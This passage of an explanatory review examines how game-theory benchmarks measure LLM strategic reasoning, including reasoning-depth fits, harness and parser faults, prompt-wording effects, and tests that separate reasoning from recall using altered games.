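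Imperfect choices can also come from differences in how far players reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* separates these differences from random errors and argues that a simulation of people has to reproduce them. In the two-thirds guessing game, fitting a single λ can't distinguish guesses clustered at 33 and 22, which suggest two levels of reasoning, from guesses scattered around 33, which suggest one level with errors.

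### Testing a claim about reasoning depth

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate reasoning depth from the effects of the setting. It tested 22 models and concluded that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in reasoning depth. An earlier version, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), gives the details for 13 games. Every model played each game 30 times.

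Jia and colleagues combine quantal responses with a cognitive hierarchy like the one Lee and Kader fitted. The average level is τ, and a level-*k* player has λ = γ*k*, so level-0 players choose at random and higher-level players are more likely to choose the options with higher expected payoffs. The factor γ is meant to account for the effect of the setting, so that τ measures depth of reasoning. They fitted τ and γ separately for each game. The table shows τ for five models in some of the games.

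| Model | Competitive game | Competitive game, higher stakes | Prisoner's dilemma | Game with two possible payoff tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.741 | 4.311 | 0.143 | 4.225 |
| o3-mini | 1.309 | 2.087 | 3.352 | 4.225 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.075 | 1.198 | 2.718 | 4.225 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.599 | 1.435 | 2.564 | 0.405 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.428 | 0.003 | 1.360 | 1.191 |

The three overall leaders were all trained to reason before answering, which fits the claim. But o1 has the highest score of all 22 models in the competitive game and nearly zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where it only had to spot a dominant action. A model's depth could vary with the game, but such a capable model is unlikely to have scored so low because it failed to see that 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

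In the prisoner's dilemma, τ can't measure depth beyond the first level, because players at every level above 0 favour defection. If γ is very large, all of these players defect, as do half of the level-0 players. The share that defects is then 1 − e^(−τ)/2, so τ only restates the defection rate. For 17 defections in 30 games, the formula gives τ = 0.143, which is o1's score. o1's choices could reflect some willingness to cooperate as easily as shallow reasoning.

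A single choice rate is also too little data to estimate both parameters. With the usual way of averaging over lower levels, τ = 3 with γ at about 0.4 fits a defection rate of 80% almost as well as τ = 0.92 with a very large γ.

The game in the last column raises a similar problem. The player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies, but the first row is dominant in both, so choosing well doesn't require reasoning about the hidden information. In one table the first row pays 10 or 5 and the second pays 7 or 3. In the other, the first pays 8 or 6 and the second pays 5 or 2. A model that looks for the largest number will choose the first row without considering the other player or the odds. Six models received the same τ of 4.225, probably because they all chose the first row every time.

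The competitive game has no dominant action, so o1's high scores there are better evidence of depth, but it has only three rows, so at most three levels can each have their own row. The higher-stakes version also casts doubt on the estimates. It doubles every payoff except the 8s, which become 15s, so the strategic problem is almost unchanged. A method that separated depth from the setting should give similar values of τ in both versions. But τ fell from 3.6 to 1.4 for QwQ-32B and from 1.4 to almost zero for Granite, and rose from almost zero to 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1.

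Jia and colleagues' results therefore support only the narrower claim that some models chose the actions favoured by the fitted model more consistently than others. Measuring depth would require games that separate the levels, such as Zhang and Sarkar's ring game. Fitting one γ to several such games, with payoffs on a common scale, would also make it harder to mistake a change in γ for a change in depth.

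## Running the games: prompts, parsers and wording

Every scoring method relies on the recorded moves, but a harness can record moves that no model chose. In the best-documented case, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 1,855 games of five types. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* reported that the models' bluffing came within 4% of equilibrium, and that models good at one kind of reasoning about others were bad at another. After checking the records against the models' raw replies, Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both results in a corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

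### Rules that match the program

Their bluffing game, Strategic Claim, is a signalling game, in which players with private information send messages about it. Each of two players privately receives a number from 1 to 6, all equally likely. Each then claims a number at least as high as their own and sets a threshold at which they will challenge the other's claim. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

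If a claim has probability *p* of being a bluff, challenging it earns 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2 on average, which is zero when *p* is one third. In equilibrium, a claim that opponents sometimes challenge is therefore a bluff one third of the time, because at any other rate one side would have a reason to change its strategy, as with bluffs in Kuhn poker.

In the exact solution, found by computer, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff by claiming a number from 3 to 6, and players with a 3 or higher always claim the number they have. Two of the six numbers lead to bluffs, so a third of all claims are bluffs. This share is the same for each claimed number because the bluffers spread their claims evenly.

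The benchmark measured bluffing only in turns where a player held a 1, 2 or 3. Equilibrium players bluff with two of those three numbers, so the target should have been 2/3, but the first release used 0.340. That figure came from a payoff table that appeared in the paper but not in the program. In that table, catching a bluff earned 3 points instead of 4, so a challenger broke even at 2/5. The prompts gave the models the real payoffs, so the testers were scoring them against a target for a different game. In the real game, an opponent could gain about 1.05 points per round against a player who followed the published strategy. Equilibrium play earns only 1.375.

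This mistake was hard to notice because the recorded bluff rate in the last two rounds was 0.344, almost exactly the wrong target of 0.340. It was also close to 1/3, the correct share of bluffs across all six numbers, but the benchmark was measuring a different share. Much of the agreement came from moves that the harness, not the models, had generated. In the models' real replies, the rate varied between 0.48 and 0.64 over the game and didn't settle near 0.340 or 2/3.

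A tester can prevent this kind of error by computing the solution from the payoffs in the program itself, then checking with separate code that no player could gain by switching. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did both for the corrected target.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma had a similar mismatch. The first release described a game that lasted a random number of rounds, from 7 to 15, with the maximum known to the players. In that game, backward induction from round 15 leads to defection in every round. But the program always ran 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the models only the current round number, so that solution did not apply to the game they played.

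Prompts can also give away the answer. The prisoner's dilemma prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* named mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium. Removing this hint made almost no difference, but only a prompt without it can test whether a model finds the equilibrium itself.

### Token limits

A token limit caps the length of a reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a reasoning model, the hidden reasoning and the visible answer often share one limit, so the model can reach it before answering. Pechon-Elkins and Chun set the limit at 1,024 tokens. In Strategic Claim, Kimi K2 Thinking returned an empty reply in 1,274 of 1,280 turns and GPT-5-mini in 1,101 of 1,280. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 returned 1,498 empty replies out of 1,920, but GPT-5-mini returned only 19. A limit that works for a model in one game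 may therefore ruin its results in another, so a trial run has to cover every game.

Tests outside game theory show how much the right token limit varies. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) gave four models up to 4,096 tokens for difficult science questions. Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B on 0.5%. In one test in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), raising the limit to about 24,000 tokens cut Phi-4-reasoning-plus's share of unfinished replies from 95.7% to 8.1%. Even with 32,768 tokens, the four reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) left 7% to 11% of their answers to hard competition mathematics unfinished, though fewer than 1% on an easier set.

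In the raw data, the signs that a model hit its token limit are empty replies, replies that break off, and token counts exactly at the limit. A failed connection can also leave an empty reply, so *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, counts replies that hit the limit separately from requests that returned nothing.

Discarding unfinished replies changes what the test measures. With a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 99.0% accuracy for completed answers and 31.8% for truncated ones. Some of that gap is probably because harder problems need longer reasoning. A tester who keeps only the completed answers therefore keeps the easier decisions and overstates the model's ability. For this reason, *Who Thinks Best* reports separate results for all questions, those each model completed, and those all the models completed.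 Raising the limit and rerunning the test is better still, especially in a repeated game, where a missing move also affects what the opponent does next.

### Parser defaults and invalid moves

When a model returned an empty reply, each game's parser filled in a value without reporting it. The damage would have been limited if the harness had recorded the reply as missing.

| Game | What the parser recorded | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected | What it looked like |
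|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | A claim of 1, and a challenge to any claim of 5 or more | 99.5% | A player who never bluffs |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defection | 78% | A ruthless player |
| Sealed-bid auction | A bid of half the item's value | 89% | Perfect equilibrium play |
| Say the Same Thing, in which two players try to name the same word | Stray text from the reply | 83% | An odd choice of word |

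The auction default is the hardest to detect because it is half the value, which is also the equilibrium bid in that auction. A model that returned nothing therefore appeared to bid expertly. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the game, and the first release attributed the drop to strategic timing. It also reported a quantal response fit for the model, but the fit described the parser's behavior.

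Enforcing the rules would have exposed the problem at once. Players hold a number higher than 1 five times in six, and a claim of 1 is then illegal. The prompt forbade claiming less than the number held, but the program accepted such claims and scored them as honest. They made up 25.9% of all recorded claims. Among the models that did reply, DeepSeek V3 claimed too little 3.2% of the time and the others at most 0.5%.

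Parsers can also misread complete replies. When an auction reply didn't follow the requested format, the parser took the first number it found as the bid. "My value is 80, so I bid 40" would count as a bid of 80. This backup rule changed between 1% and 11% of the bids from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The remedy is to store the raw reply, the reason it ended and the parsed move separately, and to leave the move blank if the reply doesn't contain one. In their audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted a move as valid only if they could recover the same move from the raw reply. They dropped a model's results for a game if fewer than half of its moves were valid.

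When a move is missing during play, the harness can ask again with a higher limit and, if that fails, abandon the game or declare a forfeit. Filling the gap with a random legal move distorts the result, as does always filling it with the same move. Suppose a model answers in 70 rounds out of 100 and cooperates in 63 of them, a rate of 90%. If the parser records defection in the other 30 rounds, the rate drops to 63%. If it chooses at random, the rate is about 78%. The tester knows only that the model would have cooperated in between 63 and 93 of the 100 rounds, and with so many moves missing, the report should give that range.

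An invalid move can still count as a failure if the claim is about reliability. For example, a company that wants an agent to finish a negotiation has good reason to penalise one that returns nothing. But a score for strategic reasoning should keep those failures separate.

### When invented moves change other models' scores

The defaults also affected the ratings of the models that had answered properly, because those models had played against the ones that hadn't. Easy wins over the two silent models raised the others' ratings in Strategic Claim by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that kept cooperating lost 116 to 144 rating points because of the forced defections. With the invalid results removed, the gap between the best and worst ratings in Strategic Claim shrank from 626 points to 136.

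This undid the comparison across abilities. The first release had reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in Strategic Claim and in Text-Dixit, a game in which one player gives a clue to a picture-like scene and predicts how confident the other will be in guessing it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun took this as a trade-off between adversarial and empathic reasoning. After the audit, only four models had valid results in both games, and the correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models are too few to settle the question. If the two abilities were unrelated, the models' rankings in the two games would still match or reverse perfectly in 2 of 24 possible orderings, or about 8% of the time, so even a perfect trade-off would miss the usual 5% standard.

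For the same four models, the correlation is −0.98 using their ratings as first recorded. It weakens to −0.36 only when the ratings exclude games against opponents whose moves the harness had made up, so the original result came from those games. A tester who removes a faulty model from the final table therefore also has to recalculate the other models' ratings without its games.

In Say the Same Thing, a different fault kept every model's rating at exactly 1500. The program gave both players the same score in every game, so each game counted as a draw and no rating could change. These ratings led to the conclusion in the first release that the task was trivially easy. The ratings were not evidence for this, but the task was in fact easy, since 99.6% of the games with complete replies ended in a match.

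### Seats and repeated runs

Two copies of the same model can get very different results depending on which player each one is. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports 50-round games between four open models in every combination. In Battle of the Sexes, player A prefers that both choose Opera, and player B prefers that both choose Football. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was player A. But the prompts also listed Opera first, so the cause could be the players' roles or the order of the options. Separating the two takes four versions of the test, one for each combination of role assignment and option order.

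The result was more extreme in matching pennies, where player A wins if the choices match and player B wins if they differ. Two of the models, each playing a copy of itself, alternated between heads and tails in step, so player A won all 50 rounds. Both copies chose heads exactly half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. A tester who always put the model in the same seat would have recorded either 50 wins or 50 losses, depending on the seat.

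These two games used a sampling temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Repeating a run therefore gives the same moves, and the model can't carry out a mixed strategy without an outside source of randomness. For this reason, the study's main games used a temperature of 0.7 and were each run 10 or 15 times.

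The number of runs matters more than the number of rounds, because choices within a run depend on one another. Suppose a model plays ten 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating in every round of five and defecting in every round of the other five. Its cooperation rate is 50%. Treating the 500 choices as independent gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but each run is effectively a single observation, so the correct standard error is about 16 points. Testers can avoid this mistake by resampling whole runs to calculate the standard error.

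Comparing two models by win rate can take far more games than most studies run. Detecting that one model beats another 57% of the time takes 356 games, by a cautious bound in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit. Each of their pairings had played 10 to 18 games of each type.

### Rewording the same game

Even with a correct record, the result may depend on how the tester describes the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play Strategic Claim against themselves with three descriptions of the same payoffs, in ten games per description. The first release reported that neither model bluffed at all under the two new descriptions. This was another invented result. The analysis program looked for past rounds in a part of the log that the new prompts had left out, found nothing, and reported the missing average as zero. The raw records gave these bluff rates for players holding 1, 2 or 3:

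| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a short narrative | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal, in academic language | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Minimal, with little more than the payoffs | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The standard errors are at most 0.05, so GPT-4o-mini's change is far too large to be due to chance. A researcher who used only the original wording would conclude that Haiku bluffs about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. With either of the other wordings, the two models' bluffing rates are hard to tell apart.

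The cause is less clear, because the descriptions differed in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff", with a worked example. The other two showed the range of legal claims each round, starting from the player's own number, which may have drawn attention to claiming more. A cleaner test would change one of these features at a time.

GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate of 0.67 under the formal wording also matches the equilibrium rate, but that alone is weak evidence of equilibrium play. An equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. In the main games, Haiku's overall bluff rate was 0.73, close to the equilibrium 2/3, but it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

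Layout alone can have just as large an effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a strategic player who maximises its payoff, writing the instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

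The layout also changed how GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperated, so the effect doesn't come only from copies of a model amplifying a small difference by reacting to each other. Against this program, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 is the largest possible gap. The model must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the paragraph.

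Changing how the prompt presented the history of earlier rounds had little effect in the same study. Some findings also hold when the story around the game changes. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that its main patterns were stable across robustness checks. A tester can't assume that a new model will, or won't, be sensitive to such changes.

### When a story carries information

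*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines strategic robustness as choosing each action just as often when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. This standard is right for a change of layout, which adds no information about the game, but too strict for a change of story that affects what the player should want or what the other player is likely to do.

An early study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), combined four games with five stories, including a meeting of chief executives, a diplomatic summit and a talk between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played all twenty combinations 300 times. These models are long out of date, but varying the game and the story separately is still a good design because it shows how much each one matters.

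The table gives a player's own points in the four games.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story in the prompt than on which game it was playing, while the reverse was true of GPT-4. But neither the story nor the game explained much of GPT-3.5's behaviour, since it mostly defected whatever the prompt. It defected even in the Prisoner's Delight, where each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. When asked to explain one such choice, it treated 2 points as more than 3.

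GPT-4 generally defected in the first two games and cooperated in the last two. Lorè and Heydari saw this as a crude division that missed the differences within each pair. But a selfish player should make the same choices if it expects the other player to cooperate with a probability *p* above one sixth. In Snowdrift, cooperating earns an average of 3 + 2*p* and defecting earns 2 + 8*p*, so defecting is better above that threshold. In Stag Hunt the two formulas are swapped, so cooperating is better above the same threshold. A model that plays two different games the same way may therefore still be able to tell them apart.

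The exception was the story about friends, in which GPT-4 cooperated in nearly every game. The goal in the prompt explains this better than the expectation that a friend will cooperate, since that expectation makes defecting more attractive in Snowdrift and doesn't change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prompts, which appear in the preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), points in the business story measure the firm's profit. In the story about friends, they measure what is best for the friendship and fits the player's values, and the stated goal is "the most harmonious outcome". Defecting against a cooperative friend in the prisoner's dilemma raises the pair's total from 10 to 12, but it leaves one friend with 10 and the other with 2. A model that cooperates may therefore have followed its instructions better than one that defects.

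The names of the actions can also affect how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, three larger models cooperated in about 90% to 100% of rounds when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, but in only 36% to 52% when they were called Circle and Square. Both prompts told the models to maximise their own total, so the labels gave them no reason to play differently. If the game is used to test reasoning about payoffs, the models made an error in at least one version.

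*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a more loaded pair of prompts. In one, the options are "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the other, they are to cooperate fairly or to "Exploit the other person for personal gain". Both prompts state the same payoffs and the same goal of maximising points. Ye and colleagues found that moralised wording raised cooperation. A model that avoids the "exploit" option may have inferred that the prompt's writer disapproves of it, which could be a sensible reading of a real request. That reaction is a relevant result in a study of dispositions, but it makes payoff reasoning harder to measure.

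A tester can separate the two by putting the missing facts into every version of the prompt. Each story could state that only the player's own points count and that the other player cooperates 70% of the time. The friends and the executives then have the same goal and the same expectations. In Snowdrift, defecting would then earn 7.6 points on average and cooperating 4.4. If a model still defects against the executive but cooperates with the friend, the tester can count the difference as a mistake.

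## Checking whether the model reasons or recalls a familiar game

A model can recall text from its training data even when the prompt states every relevant fact about a game. Textbooks have covered the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors and Nim for decades, usually with the solution close to the rules, and language models are trained on a great deal of such text. A model that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each may have worked this out from the payoffs, or it may be repeating its training text. Its score is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires a game whose solution wasn't in that text.

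### Three checks

The simplest check is to rename the actions without changing the payoffs. The right answer stays the same, so a model that plays worse was probably relying on the names. A model that plays equally well may still have recognised the game, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 suggest the prisoner's dilemma whatever the actions are called.

A sharper check is to change the payoffs so that the right answer changes too. A model that still gives the old answer is probably recalling it, and consistently giving the new answer shows that the model has used the new payoffs. The tester has to make sure that the right answer does change. Doubling every payoff in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, leaves defecting dominant, so a model could still answer correctly from memory.

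The third check uses a program to generate unnamed games with random payoffs. A model can't have memorised the answer to a game that didn't exist before the test. But failure is harder to interpret, since a random game may be more difficult than a famous one. The tester therefore needs to compare the model's results with its results on famous games of the same size and answer format, and with the results of simple rules that involve no strategic reasoning.

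TMGBench, from 2024, was an early attempt to test models on more than the famous games. A player can rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game in 24 ways, without ties, so two players have 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns only relabels a game, which leaves 576/4 = 144 different games. TMGBench covers all of them, and most have no well-known name. Nie and colleagues say it improved coverage of both game types and stories. But the list is short and public, so later models may have been trained on it.

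### Rock-paper-scissors with one result tripled

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1. Suppose paper now beats rock for 3 points, and the other two results stay the same. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the average payoffs are:

- rock: *s* − 3*p*
- paper: 3*r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

The two players are in identical positions, so the value of the game is zero, and in equilibrium each move must have an average payoff of zero. That gives *s* = 3*p*, *s* = 3*r* and *p* = *r*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, equilibrium play is 1/5 rock, 1/5 paper and 3/5 scissors.

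A win with paper now earns the most points, but equilibrium players choose paper less often than before. Although scissors never wins more than 1 point, it becomes the most common move because it beats paper and never risks losing 3. A player who keeps the familiar even mix loses an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

An even split among rock, paper and scissors suggests that the model is recalling the familiar game. Choosing paper more often suggests that it is pursuing the prize, and choosing scissors about 60% of the time suggests that it has solved the new game.

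Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues used this game in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They say a shift towards "higher-reward actions" would show that a model had adapted. That description fits playing paper better than playing scissors, so a tester should state the target as numbers.

The experiment covered six models, none of them current, and tested two of them also in a mode that lets the model think before it answers. Each match lasted 24 rounds, and the averages appear to come from five matches each. The table shows the average points in the tripled game when the prompt asked only for a move. Each model played against a copy of itself and four programs. One program played the equilibrium mix, one repeated a fixed cycle of moves, one adapted to the model's play, and one copied the model's last move (tit-for-tat).

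| Model | Copy of itself | Equilibrium | Fixed cycle | Adaptive | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 0.2 | −4.0 | 9.2 | 29.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.6 | −3.8 | 35.0 | 13.6 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2.4 | 4.6 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −3.0 | −1.8 | 34.4 | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | −8.8 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
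| DeepSeek-R1 | −10.4 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | −0.2 | −1.0 | 34.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

These scores can't establish Georgousis and colleagues' conclusions that many models stayed close to the even mix and that the stronger Claude models adapted better to the new payoffs. Two copies of a model that play the same way average zero against each other, whatever mix they use. The even mix and the correct mix also earn the same against a program that plays the equilibrium, as in the earlier two-by-two game.

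The high scores against the fixed cycle don't show adaptation either. The best reply to a predictable rock is paper, whether it wins 1 point or 3. A player who wins every round against the cycle earns 24 points in the ordinary game and 40 in the tripled one with the same moves. When told to think step by step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode scored 21 out of 24 in the first and 34.8 out of 40 in the second, or about 87% of the maximum each time. It could have done this without taking the changed payoffs into account. The same is true of the scores against tit-for-tat, which is just as predictable.

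The study's tables don't show how often each model chose each move, which would have shown whether it was reasoning or recalling the familiar game. Over the 120 choices in five matches, an equilibrium player would choose scissors about 72 times, and a player using the familiar mix would choose it about 40 times.

### When rock beats paper

A much more revealing change in the study reverses the usual rules, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock, all for 1 point. The prompt states these rules in full. A model that predicts the fixed cycle correctly but replies with the usual winning move will lose every round and score −24. The table shows the scores against the cycle when the model is asked only for a move and when it is asked to think step by step first.

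| Model | Ordinary rules, move only | Ordinary rules, step by step | Reversed rules, move only | Reversed rules, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | 3.8 | −4.4 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 19.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 21.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | 19.6 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | 19.8 | −7.2 | 12.8 |
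| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8 | 12.4 | −7.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | 19.0 | −7.4 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −1.0 | −12.4 | −6.2 |

With the move-only prompt, every score was positive under the ordinary rules and all but one were negative under the reversed rules. Random choices would score zero on average, so the negative scores suggest that the ordinary rules were still influencing the models. Some of the individual averages are very uncertain, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance.

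The step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from −12.4 to 18.4, almost as high as its score under the ordinary rules. The model could evidently follow the new rules, but often didn't when it answered immediately. The same model can therefore use either recall or reasoning to choose a move, and the prompt can affect which it uses. The paper gives a limit of 50 tokens per reply, which would leave little room for reasoning, so a higher limit might have raised the score further.

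The most extreme result came from Mistral Large when each move was the majority vote of several replies. In the ordinary game, it won all 24 rounds against the cycling opponent. When both the rules and the payoffs changed, it lost all 24, for the lowest possible score of −40. There were apparently only two matches of each kind, and the model won even the first round of the ordinary game, before it had seen any of the opponent's moves, so it may have been following a sequence of its own that happened to fit the cycle. But it wasn't using the stated rules when it lost 24 rounds in a row with every result in its prompt.

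### A prisoner's dilemma with a different solution

The study made similar changes to a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 4 points each, two defectors got 2 each, a lone defector got 6 and a lone cooperator got 1. Swapping the 4 and the 6 turns this into a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a player who cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates against tit-for-tat were mostly between 10% and 20%. With the Stag Hunt payoffs and the move-only prompt, the rate was about 70% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 10% for DeepSeek-R1.

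DeepSeek-R1 may have been repeating the familiar answer to the prisoner's dilemma, or it may have defected because it thought the other player would probably defect. Defecting is reasonable for a player who expects that, as in the Stag Hunt in the previous section. In this game, cooperating is better only if the other player's chance of cooperating is above one third. Asking the model what it expected the other player to do would help separate the two explanations.

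Georgousis and colleagues also renamed the actions Stag and Hare, with and without the change in payoffs. They report that the new names alone slowed some models' adaptation, and that changing both names and payoffs led to play much like the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. However, the two sets of results appear to be swapped. In the results labelled as changing only the names, two copies of a model score 96 points each, but 16 rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would give each copy only 64. With the Stag Hunt payoffs, two cooperators would earn 96 each.

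If the labels are swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 played nearly the same way when only the names changed, and played differently when the payoffs changed. In this game, then, the three models seem to have followed the payoffs rather than the names, which is better evidence of reasoning than the paper's summary suggests.

### Games without names

Nie and colleagues used the third check by generating zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names. They trained Qwen3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, only on solved two-by-two and three-by-three games. The table shows how many games each player passed by the exploitability standard described earlier. The first two columns use the best of four answers.

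| Game size | Untrained model | Trained model | Trained model, first answer only | Single action with the best worst case | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 72% | 18% |
| 3 × 3 | 18% | 97% | 84% | 74% | 4% |
| 5 × 5 | 2% | 61% | 33% | 28% | 4% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 32% | 12% | 10% | 4% |

They conclude that the untrained model recalls the solutions to famous games but can't work out solutions to new games. The second half of this claim is well supported for this model and this answer format, since the model did worse than the safest-action rule even with four attempts.

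The first half needs a fair comparison with famous games, which the paper doesn't provide. It reports perfect accuracy on textbook games but gives no procedure or table of results. Its examples, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, also have equilibria in which each player takes a single action, and naming an action is much easier than calculating two sets of probabilities. A better comparison would use matching pennies with its name, then the same payoffs without the name, then a version with one payoff changed, all in the same answer format.

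The answer format may also have hidden some of the model's ability. The model had to return only a structured list of probabilities, so it had little chance to work through the calculation in writing. With the same format, the larger Qwen3 32B gave a readable answer just 8% of the time, and Nie and colleagues don't treat its near-zero score as a test of reasoning. In Foster's sample of replies, two larger models that could reason before answering always worked out the equilibrium of a two-by-two game. Results from a 9-billion-parameter model that has to answer at once are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

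Showing the untrained model three solved games lowered its score on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model was matching templates instead of learning a method. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

Training did improve the model, but the rise from 2% to 61% overstates the gain because those figures count the best of four answers. On its first answer, the trained model barely beat the simple rule in the five-by-five games, and with only 50 games in the test, that gap could easily be due to chance. Its lead is much clearer in the small games it trained on.

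Other tests suggest that the trained model did more than memorize answers. Reordering a game's rows and columns, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged, had little effect on the quality of its answers. Nie and colleagues also hid three-by-three games inside larger ones by adding actions that no sensible player would choose.

The two-by-two game from the section on simultaneous games shows how this works. Its payoffs to the row player range from −2 to 3, so the row player will never choose an added row that always pays −3. The column player will never choose an added column that pays the row player 4 against both original rows. Adding both makes the game three-by-three without changing its solution.

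When Nie and colleagues expanded three-by-three games to twelve-by-twelve in this way, the trained model passed 95% of them. It passed 6% when random payoffs surrounded the small game instead, and about 1% of ordinary random games of that size. The model can therefore handle a large table if most of it is irrelevant. But it may not be reasoning about dominated actions. The added rows all contain unusually low numbers and the added columns unusually high ones, so a model could learn to ignore them without considering what the other player would do. A harder version would add actions only slightly worse than an existing one, so that their numbers don't stand out.

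### Familiar games in disguise

The best evidence against the explanation that models simply recall familiar games comes from Rada and Lisý, whose August 2026 study covered more recent models. They disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim without changing which moves were best. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without the board. A harder version adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. Another uses the original numbers as the lengths of jumps across a river 15 units wide.

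The table shows how often six of the nine models chose a best move, and how often the summaries of their reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary game: best move | Numbers plus 5: best move | Numbers plus 5: named | River story: best move | River story: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% | 42% | 84% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 78% | 54% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 26% | 70% | 19% |
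| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 99% | 63% | 72% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 99.5% | 44% | 99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 98% |

Five of the nine models never dropped by more than about two percentage points in any disguise. In Nim, the biggest drops came in a version where players add stones to reach fixed targets instead of removing stones. GPT-OSS 120B fell the most there, but only from 98% to 92%.

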